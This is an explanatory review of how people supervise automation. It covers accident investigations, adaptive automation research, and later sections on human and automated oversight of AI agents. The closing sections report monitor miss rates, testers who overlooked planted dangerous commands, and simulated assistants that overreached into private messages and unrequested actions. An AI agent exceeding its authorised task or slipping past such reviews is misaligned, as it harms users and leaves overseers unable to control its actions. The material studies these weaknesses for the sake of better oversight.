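On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. A camera filmed the operator, but it did not work as an engagement check because nobody was watching and nothing warned her when she looked away.

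NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

- **About 6 seconds before impact:** The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down.
- **5.6 seconds:** The system detected the pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.
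- **1.2 seconds:** The system determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not brake hard enough to avoid it. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency just to reduce the force of a collision, so it relied on the operator to act.
- **About 1 second:** The operator looked up.
- **0.02 seconds:** She began to steer.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving.

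Uber had previously put a second operator in each test vehicle. A new tablet display simplified monitoring, but the NTSB concluded that removing the second person increased the demands on the remaining operator and took away a safeguard. Uber could review videos of its operators afterwards but rarely did.

The operator's distraction and the rarity of the reviews are established facts. The NTSB also judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. This is plausible, since even the faulty system detected her more than five seconds before impact. The effect of a second operator is less certain. That person might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the phone, but two people can each assume that the other is watching, much as staff in the Swedish emergency departments sometimes left alarms to their colleagues.

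After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's safety systems available during tests. The NTSB said the staffing and monitoring changes began to address the oversight failures. Because Uber made these changes together, a better safety record afterwards would not show which of them had helped.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing automated vehicles on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and that NHTSA check whether the company's plans include adequate monitoring of operators. The NTSB also urged Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before granting a testing permit.

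### Air France 447

An engagement check would probably not have prevented the loss of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its conclusions in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the central findings. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a different mode. The two copilots then had to fly by hand while the captain was out of the cockpit, and their control inputs destabilised the aircraft.

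Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, AVweb reports, but the pilots did not recover. The descent from 35,000 feet took no more than four and a half minutes, according to AeroSafety World (2012).

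Recorders can show what pilots did with the controls but not why. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators attributed the excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", made worse by the lack of training. That explanation is reasonable, but they could not ask the pilots. They also named the pilots' failure to apply the airspeed procedure as a cause, which implies that applying it would have saved the aircraft. This is plausible too, because the airspeed data was lost only temporarily.

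The accident shows that returning work to people can itself be dangerous. Unlike the participants in the laboratory handbacks, the Air France copilots received control without notice, because of a failure, and with unreliable airspeed information. Bainbridge had warned of takeovers like this. Other crews would probably have struggled too, since nearly all the Boeing 747 pilots in the later experiment also failed to avoid a stall warning when their airspeed readings were wrong.

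Handbacks meant to keep people engaged should happen while the automation still works, so that the automation can take over again if they struggle. Handbacks should also cover the situations people may have to handle, using a simulator for those such as false airspeed readings at 35,000 feet.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study cases where a safeguard failed, so their reports don't show how often it works. Suppose that 1,000 distracted drivers approach a hazard and an alert makes 990 of them look up in time. The other ten crash. If a worse alert makes only 500 look up, 500 crash. Reports on individual crashes would look much the same for both alerts, because the alert failed in every crash. The same applies to handbacks, since there is seldom a major investigation when a crew loses its airspeed readings and flies on safely.

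Ford's recording equipment adds to this problem. The camera module saves data only after an event such as an airbag deployment, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking, so it saves nothing when a driver responds to an alert by looking up and calmly changing lanes. Ford separately collects data on alerts and changes in gaze from a random sample of cars, and could use it to calculate how often and how quickly drivers look up. Those figures still would not show how many crashes the alerts prevented, because there is usually no hazard ahead when a driver looks away.

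Crash counts are also incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. NTSB suspects differences in reporting explain much of the gap, because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically. The totals are therefore a poor guide to which company's system or driver monitoring is safer.

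It is also hard to tell from individual cases how much the automation contributed to a driver's distraction. The NTSB attributed both Ford drivers' behaviour partly to overreliance on BlueCruise. But people also look at navigation screens and phones when driving by hand, and investigators could not compare the driver's behaviour with and without the automation in either case. Studies of everyday driving can include that comparison, as the Volvo study did.

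Comparing crash rates between otherwise similar cars can show whether a whole system improves safety. The NTSB cites a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of Nissan and BMW models, which found that cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Comparing cars with different engagement checks would be more useful for judging these remedies.

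One accident can still establish that a design has a fault. Ford can learn that a phone held in front of the windscreen can fool its camera without knowing how often drivers do this. But stricter monitoring will produce more alerts, many of them when the road ahead is clear, and only records of ordinary driving can show whether drivers would keep responding.

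## Why adaptive automation has rarely left the laboratory

Records of ordinary use could also show whether adaptive automation keeps supervisors engaged, but few adaptive systems have been in ordinary use. O'Hara and Higgins looked for them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and by 2020 had found few in any industry. In the nuclear systems they describe, the operator makes most of the changes to the level of automation, so those systems are strictly adaptable rather than adaptive.

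### How far the main systems got

The nuclear system closest to everyday use is General Electric's power generation control system. It helps with normal operations in the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that first went into commercial operation in Japan in 1996. Operators choose one of three levels. At the manual level, they decide and act without the system's help. At the semi-automated level, it monitors the plant and the operators' actions and gives advice. At the automatic level, it carries out control actions itself, except on safety-related systems, where it prompts the operator to act. After an abnormal event such as an emergency reactor shutdown, it reverts to manual by itself. That change is adaptive in the strict sense, but it returns work to operators when they are likely to be busiest.

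The French power company Électricité de France developed a prototype called FITNESS for its next generation of plants. Its designers reasoned that no fixed level of automation suits every situation, so they let operators decide during operation how much of a procedure to leave to the computer. FITNESS ran only on a plant simulator. O'Hara and Higgins found no published experimental evaluation of it, so outsiders can't tell whether FITNESS worked badly or was dropped for other reasons.

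When O'Hara and Higgins visited the American reactor company NuScale in 2016, it had not finished its design but planned to include several adaptive features. After a reactor shutdown, the alarm system would silence itself and the main display would switch to information about the event. Start-up would pause at checkpoints until operators had verified each stage. Operators would periodically do some automated tasks by hand to preserve their skills.

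The US military spent much more on its "associate" programmes, which developed software meant to behave like a capable junior crew member (Miller and Dorneich, 2006, *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*). An associate inferred what the pilot was trying to do, suggested plans, rearranged the displays and, with permission, operated some of the aircraft's systems. The Pilot's Associate, for single-seat fighters, began in the mid-1980s with two contracts of about $40 million each from the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. By 1991, both teams had demonstrated a full mission in simulation.

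The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate program, for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters, cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999 after a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. O'Hara and Higgins describe a simulator evaluation in which four crews flew with and without a display of the system's estimate of what they were doing. The pilots liked the display and reported a lower workload with it, but they did not rate their own performance higher.

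Miller and Dorneich do not explain why neither associate became standard equipment, although Miller has worked on most of the associate programmes. Both projects were demonstrations that reached their planned end, so they may have stopped because nobody paid for the next stage. Miller and Dorneich cite a company's 2004 statement that parts of the technology were going into the F-22 fighter. Other parts went to the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009 for much broader reasons.

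De Greef and Arciszewski's *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* describes software that Dutch researchers built for naval officers, who must identify the ships and aircraft around them and defend against threats. The software makes its own assessment of every contact alongside the officer's. If the two assessments increasingly disagree and the officer is slow to respond, the software infers that the officer is overloaded and takes over some contacts. It should give them back when activity dies down. A separate safeguard acts on individual urgent cases, such as an unidentified aircraft that has come too close.

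Eight Dutch navy officers and assistants tested the system on a simulated ship. They performed clearly better with the adaptive mode than without it, and their ratings of workload and trust did not differ. This is one of the stronger results for adaptive automation because the participants were professionals using realistic equipment. But the scenarios lasted only about 20 minutes, and de Greef and Arciszewski report no use at sea.

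### What recent reviews found

Reviews from 2024 give little sign that this has changed. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, searched for aviation research published from 2014 to 2023. After removing duplicates and irrelevant articles, they kept 133 of 2,555 search results, and only 13 of those used an actual application of adaptive automation. Most of the rest were literature reviews, design specifications or discussions of what such a system might do. The team, from a US Army laboratory, planned to use its findings to design systems for further experiments. The laboratory's 2026 study of Army aviators still used a desktop simulation.

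Manufacturing is at a similar stage. In *Adaptive Automation: status of research and future challenge*, Bernabei and Costantino (2024) reviewed 181 documents and found few practical uses in factories, most of them tests on assembly work. They regard adaptive automation as already successful in aviation and cars, which seems to contradict the Army review. Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions, since they count systems that the operator switches. Reviews of published research may also miss military or commercial systems whose developers have no reason to publish.

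### Noisy sensors and uncertain thresholds

A common explanation is that machines cannot measure an operator's state well enough. O'Hara and Higgins note that physiological signals can change quickly, body movement interferes with them, and nobody knows whether they would work in a control room. Bernabei and Costantino add that the equipment can be expensive and intrusive, thresholds must be set for each person, and employers would have to protect sensitive data about their workers.

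The Dutch experiment shows that noise is not the only difficulty. In runs without adaptive help, participants responded more slowly and left more contacts waiting in the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous contacts, but they did not rate their workload higher. One said he should have given the maximum rating because he had not finished all the work. De Greef and Arciszewski conclude that participants had kept their effort comfortable by neglecting less important contacts. A system that relied on how busy people felt would not have detected that they were falling behind.

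Performance measures can also mislead. In the smuggling scenarios, the officers left more of the system's prompts unanswered than the assistants did. The researchers think this is because officers normally concentrate on difficult cases and leave easy ones to an assistant. Software could misclassify that sensible habit as overload.

The associates mostly did without physiological measurements and inferred the pilot's intentions from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. They still did not become standard equipment, and poor sensors cannot explain why. Sensing can also work outside the laboratory when the state being measured is simple enough, as in cars that monitor the driver's gaze.

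Setting thresholds is a related problem, since a poorly chosen one can make a task switch constantly between the operator and the automation or never return to the operator. O'Hara and Higgins found very little research on how to choose thresholds. They also found no good evidence on how many arrangements of tasks an operator can keep track of, or how long each should last. The nuclear systems largely avoid the problem because they reassign tasks on an operator's command, which needs no threshold, or after a reactor shutdown, which is unmistakable.

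This pattern is consistent with thresholds being a real barrier, but one that can be overcome. In 2011 and 2012, Gloria Calhoun and colleagues gave people supervising simulated drones more automation when their performance score fell below a preset level, and less when it rose above one. Participants analysed images better than they did with static automation. A team can therefore find workable thresholds for one job without a general theory, but it may have to repeat the work for every new job and perhaps for every operator.

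### Confusion, certification and liability

Operators who do not know which tasks are theirs may leave something undone or interfere with the machine. Research on airliners' flight computers shows that this is a serious risk. According to O'Hara and Higgins, pilots monitor mode changes poorly and often miss them. The computer may change mode without the pilot noticing, stay in the same mode when the pilot expects a change, or switch to a different mode from the one the pilot expected. A clear display helps pilots notice changes, and cross-checks help when an expected change does not happen.

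However, airlines use these computers every day despite the confusion, because the automation is useful enough to justify the risk. Confusion alone is therefore unlikely to keep adaptive systems out of use. It is a stronger objection when the benefit is small, or when the system changes the tasks without a request from the operator.

Certification could be a bigger obstacle, because a regulator has to consider each arrangement of tasks and the changes between them. If each of five tasks can be either manual or automatic, there are 32 possible arrangements and 992 possible changes between them. With only three preset arrangements, there are six changes. Presets also let an airline or power company train people for each arrangement, but they fit any particular situation less closely.

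Regulators approve automation whose behaviour varies, such as the Airbus flight controls that changed mode when Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings. A change triggered by an estimate of the operator's mental state would be newer and harder to test, because testers cannot reproduce a mental state as exactly as they can a failed sensor. Vogl and colleagues recommend rigorous certification and simple computation for predictive algorithms in the cockpit. Certification is therefore a plausible barrier, but none of the nuclear or military systems described here is known to have failed because a regulator rejected it.

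The evidence that liability has kept adaptive automation in the laboratory is thinner still. O'Hara and Higgins point out that people remain responsible even when designers give a machine authority to act. Miller and Dorneich argue that a pilot who is responsible for an aircraft's actions must have the final say over them, and that the laws of war require a person to authorise the use of force, but they name no system that liability stopped. These concerns give designers a reason to let operators choose or veto changes, but they do not rule out adaptive automation.

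### Who wants control, and who pays

There is better evidence that operators dislike losing control. Miller and Dorneich report that pilots were often unwilling to use associate systems in realistic settings unless they could control or override them. The developers responded by letting pilots decide before a mission what the associate could do without asking. In the Army's version, pilots could also correct the associate in flight, for example by telling it that they did not intend to attack.

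In a 2014 driving experiment, Makoto Itoh and Toshiyuki Inagaki found a similar conflict between effectiveness and acceptance. A system that helped drivers avoid a passing car could sound an alert, stiffen the steering wheel or take over the steering. Taking over worked best, but drivers found it less acceptable than the other two.

These findings mainly concern systems that take work away from people. A system designed to prevent disengagement would often give operators more control instead. Operators who would rather leave the automation on may object to that too, but not because they fear losing control. This explanation therefore fits the associates better than the ten-minute handbacks used in the laboratory.

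Cost is harder to judge. Miller and Dorneich estimate that more than 15 associate programmes in at least five countries together cost over $240 million. The two large American programmes account for about two-thirds of that, so a lack of research money did not hold them back. Installing and certifying a system across a fleet, and training everyone to use it, would have cost extra, but Miller and Dorneich give no figures for this.

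The incentives of the companies that buy automation may matter more than the price. O'Hara and Higgins quote a 2012 estimate that labour makes up well over half the cost of operating and maintaining a typical nuclear plant. Companies can reduce that cost by automating enough work to employ fewer people. NuScale, for example, planned to have as few as six licensed operators run up to 12 reactors from one control room. Handing tasks back to operators who have little to do takes up their time and saves no money immediately. It would help them handle rare failures better, but a company may never see that benefit in its accounts.

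### Results from students on simplified tasks

Buyers also have reason to doubt that laboratory results would hold in their workplaces. O'Hara and Higgins compared the experiments they reviewed with the nuclear plants they wanted to learn about:

| | Typical experiment | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly students with little training | Licensed crews with specialist support |
| System | Simplified desktop simulation | Complete plant |
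| Tasks | A small, simplified set | Normal operation and emergencies |
| Displays and controls | A few | A full control room for a crew |

Such differences can change whether an effect appears, as well as its size. In an earlier Dutch experiment, 18 students rated their workload higher as the number of contacts rose from 9 to 19 to 34. In the later experiment, the navy participants' ratings did not reflect the harder scenarios. The navy scenarios were all demanding and differed less from one another than the students' did, so the two experiments don't cleanly compare students with professionals. But a designer who had seen only the first experiment might have trusted the ratings too much.

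Another limitation is that most research tests automation under normal conditions, not when it breaks down, according to *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, a review of 14 empirical studies (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023). A company worried about disengaged supervisors most needs to know how those supervisors handle a breakdown.

Weak evidence is probably both a cause and a result of the lack of deployment. Companies hesitate to adopt systems that nobody has tested in their industry, and researchers cannot collect operating data until someone adopts one. Better evidence might be necessary for adoption, but it was not enough for the helicopter associate, which pilots tested in a real aircraft and which still did not become standard.

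### Did adaptive automation spread under other names?

Whether adaptive automation has rarely left the laboratory depends on what counts as adaptive. O'Hara and Higgins include systems that change at the operator's command, but they exclude a simple switch between manual and automatic because operators do not usually base that choice on their own workload or a similar state. General Electric's system seems not to qualify either, since its operators can choose a level for any reason. If every operator-selected change counted, ordinary cruise control would qualify, and adaptive automation would have been common for decades. Miller and Dorneich broaden the idea in another way by calling Microsoft's animated Office Assistant the most widely deployed associate, because it too tried to infer what its user wanted.

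The strict sense of adaptive automation, which counts only changes that the system makes itself, is more useful. To count as a remedy for disengagement, a system must also give work back to a supervisor who has too little to do or has stopped paying attention.

| System | What triggers a change | Which way the work moves |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric's reactor control | Operator's choice, or an abnormal event | Either way by choice, to the operator after an event |
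| FITNESS | Operator's choice | Either way |
| Military associates | Inferred intentions and the situation | Mostly to the machine |
| Dutch naval system | Urgent events, performance and task load | To the machine, then back when things are quieter |
| Automatic emergency braking | An imminent collision | To the machine |
| Lockout in a partly automated car | Repeated inattention | To the driver, as a penalty |

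Adaptive automation in the strict sense has spread. Automatic emergency braking is now common in cars, and since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that steers them away from the ground if the pilot does not act in time. Both systems have a clear trigger and act briefly in an emergency. Bernabei and Costantino likewise judge that critical external events are more practical triggers than measurements of the operator.

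But these systems rescue people or relieve them of work. The car lockout returns the steering to an inattentive driver, but to deter misuse, not to provide useful practice. General Electric's system returns work because something has gone wrong. Systems that routinely hand tasks back to keep a supervisor alert remain very rare, and the success of emergency automation is weak evidence that they would work.

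The rival explanation is that adaptive automation offers too little benefit to justify its complexity. The evidence that it relieves overload is mixed. Calhoun's drone experiments and the Dutch naval study found that performance was better with adaptation than without it. In a 2009 experiment, students supervising simulated drones and ground vehicles noticed more changes and reported a lower workload with help triggered by their performance than with static automation, but their situation awareness was no better. Saghafian and colleagues found inconsistent evidence that systems need to adapt to perform better. They also cite Calhoun's later conclusion that, in direct comparisons, letting operators choose the level of automation led to better performance and a lower perceived workload than letting the system choose it.

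The added complexity is harder to justify for handbacks meant to prevent disengagement. The laboratory benefit was short-lived and did not appear in the largest replication, and a fixed schedule did about as well as a performance trigger. A company could therefore try scheduled manual work before paying for sensors and adaptive software. These weak results are the more convincing explanation for the lack of such systems, although no published trial has measured their benefit in real work. A small improvement in attention could still be very valuable where a missed failure could kill people.

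### What a convincing field trial would need

A trial should compare three arrangements among professionals doing their normal jobs: continuous automation, manual work on a fixed schedule, and manual work when sensors indicate that a person needs it. The second and third groups should spend the same total time working by hand. If those two groups performed equally well, the sensors would be unnecessary. Researchers should assign people or whole crews at random and follow them for months, so that the novelty wears off and any effect on skill has time to appear.

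Real failures are too rare to measure how well people detect them, so the trial would need harmless planted faults, like the fake weapons in baggage screening. Suppose people catch 70% of planted faults with continuous automation, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80%. If every result were independent, they would need about 290 faults in each group. But each person's results are correlated, because some people are consistently better than others. With ten faults per person and a modest correlation of 0.1, the number rises to about 550 faults, or 55 people, in each group. The three groups would need about 165 people in total, each facing one planted fault a month for ten months.

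That is far larger than the experiments on eight naval personnel or 18 students, but a large security agency or a group of process plants could manage it. The researchers should also test operators' understanding during the work and their manual skill before and after the trial. They should count how often operators override the system or mistake whose task it is, since new errors could offset a gain in detection. The best place to start would be routine work on equipment that is not critical to safety, where a badly timed handback would do little harm.

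## Experiments and usage records on people who supervise AI systems

In a large field trial of breast screening, AI software determined how many people would examine each X-ray. Adaptive automation has not had a field trial on that scale.

### Routing mammograms to one reader or two

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores.

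*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 examinations instead of 200, which is consistent with the 44% reduction in workload given in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the saving depends mainly on where the screening programme sets the threshold for a second reader.

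The final results appeared in January 2026. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

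| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. That 12% difference could be due to chance, since the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

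The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can use far fewer readings without missing many more cancers. It is much weaker evidence about radiologists' attention, because it measured cancers and workload without measuring how carefully they read. The software both routed the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot separate the effects of routing and marking. Routing also concentrates cancers among high-scoring mammograms, making them rarer among the rest. People miss more targets when targets are rare,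 so single readers might have become less careful with low-scoring mammograms. The overall results could still look good if the software was usually right.

A better test of attention would be how many cancers single readers found when the software gave a low score. They might miss some, because *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a separate study in which wrong AI ratings misled radiologists at every level of experience. MASAI also did not test how well radiologists read without AI afterwards. The Polish colonoscopy study found a decline in unaided performance after AI use.

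Another way to allocate cases is to give people only those the AI is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only a statistically non-significant 5 points when it was wrong. Giving people the right cases therefore helps little if the AI's answer then sways them.

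### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three versions with about 200 people making decisions about nutrition. People either answered first and could then revise their answer, waited for the advice to appear, or had to ask for it. People in these versions accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often disliked the designs that worked best.

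Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the approach with an AI that malfunctioned, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy was 90% in the first ten cases, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first, and the other half had to commit to their own answer before seeing it.

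Accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. In those last ten, people who had committed to an answer first scored 52%, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 65% for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that committing first helped. This group's first answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse. They heard the sounds well enough, but gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, which suggests that repeated disagreement made them doubt themselves more than the AI.

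Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. A real system might fail more gradually or after months of good service, and physicians would usually know more about the patient. Still, the result casts doubt on committing to an answer first as a way to catch a failing system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it may help doctors keep practising, because they must answer every case themselves. However, they save little or no time.

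### Showing advice only where it should help

A system can also withhold advice when people would probably do better without it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of advice on a case as the expected error without it minus the expected error with it. If people get one kind of case wrong 30% of the time alone and 20% with advice, the advice is worth 10 percentage points and the system should show it. If they get another kind wrong 10% of the time alone and 15% with advice, the value is −5 points and the system should withhold it. When advice is costly, the system shows it only for the cases where it is worth most.

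The system estimates these values from decisions that different people made on the same cases, with and without advice. In two experiments, letting the system choose when to show advice worked as well as or better than letting people choose, depending on the task. People seemed less willing to follow advice that appeared automatically than advice they had requested.

This method predicts the accuracy of an average person, so it cannot adjust for someone who is tired or unusually skilled. It is closer to a fixed allocation for each kind of case than to adaptive automation. People might also learn that silence means an easy case and stop looking carefully, much as they can rely too heavily on an alarm that hasn't sounded.

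*When not to help* (2025) addresses lasting engagement more directly. It proposes that the AI withhold advice in familiar cases so that people keep paying attention to its advice in others. But the paper tested this idea on simulated people and assumed the AI was never wrong.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer. Both originally relied on approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. This arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan's scale.

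Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures do not prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some requests closely. However, they may reject a plan because they want something different, which is not the same skill as spotting danger.

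In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Using the testers and the check together would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had less at stake than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Even so, real users would have to be several times as alert as the testers to be a strong safeguard.

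People also turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but someone who has turned off the prompts can stop an action only by interrupting. Also, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with oversight.

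Both companies have since replaced most routine prompts with automated review. Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. It lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, while a separate AI model checks riskier actions. If the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets approval prompts again. In an earlier evaluation, the model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

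OpenAI's system works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example from inside the company, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would previously have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 of these and refused seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user in only three cases.

### Do fewer prompts improve scrutiny?

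In theory, asking reviewers about fewer actions should help, because each prompt uses up some of their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that asking about more actions can make a system less safe once reviewers tire. The rates from Anthropic's test illustrate this. Suppose one system asks about every action, and its tired reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones. A second system asks about only a few actions, which include 80% of the dangerous ones, and its fresher reviewer catches 17% of those. The second reviewer catches about 14% of all dangerous actions, nearly three times as many as the first, but still very few.

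*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared permission designs in an experiment, analysing data from 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the rest. A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action.

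| Average result | Approve everything | AI screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unauthorised action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

With AI screening, seven of the ten prompts concerned unauthorised actions, compared with seven of 18 when people approved everything. People refused slightly fewer of these actions with AI screening, so there was no sign that risk-ranked prompts sharpened their judgement. The sessions were too short to produce much fatigue, so the experiment did not test the main advantage of asking less often. People may also have welcomed some of the unauthorised actions, since everyone in the third group who was asked about an unauthorised phone call to the airport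 approved it.

The third group did worst, mainly because 81% of its rules were "ask", which postponed the decision. Yan recruited some of this group separately after the random assignment, so its results are somewhat less reliable than those of the other two.

Clearer prompts might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. This was mostly because people had turned on automatic approval, but in 31 cases it was because the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and people still approved many actions that went beyond the task.

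So far, there is much stronger evidence that fewer prompts are more convenient than that people examine the remaining ones better. The safety gains come from the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, Anthropic reports serious harm the user did not explicitly ask for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap. Neither company's figures show how carefully people consider the few requests that still reach them.

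### What programmers learn when AI helps

Someone who reviews an agent's code has to understand it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The gap was widest on finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

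Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Groups that had it write most of the code or repeatedly asked it to fix errors averaged between 24% and 39%. Groups that asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged between 65% and 86%. Each group had only two to seven people. Participants also chose their own approach, so the higher scores may reflect more curious or able programmers asking better questions.

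Agents that edit code directly bring a programmer's job closer to pure supervision. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a simple web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and they could accept or reject each change. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users completed the game more accurately, but their understanding of their own code was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Their advantage largely disappeared when everyone had to add features without the agent, though they still preferred it.

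In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on the task and those without it scored 69%. In a quiz on what they had done, the AI group scored 41% immediately and 39% two days later, while the others scored 53% and 52%. Since neither group forgot much, the AI group seems to have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. These students resemble the later operators Bainbridge worried about, who never did the work by hand.

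Not every study finds harm. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a code generator did not damage learning among 69 people aged 10 to 17. The controlled studies are also small and last hours or days. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site over several years. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Stronger programmers may use AI to support their practice rather than replace it, though an observational study cannot establish that. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that current evidence does not show AI eroding learning at scale.

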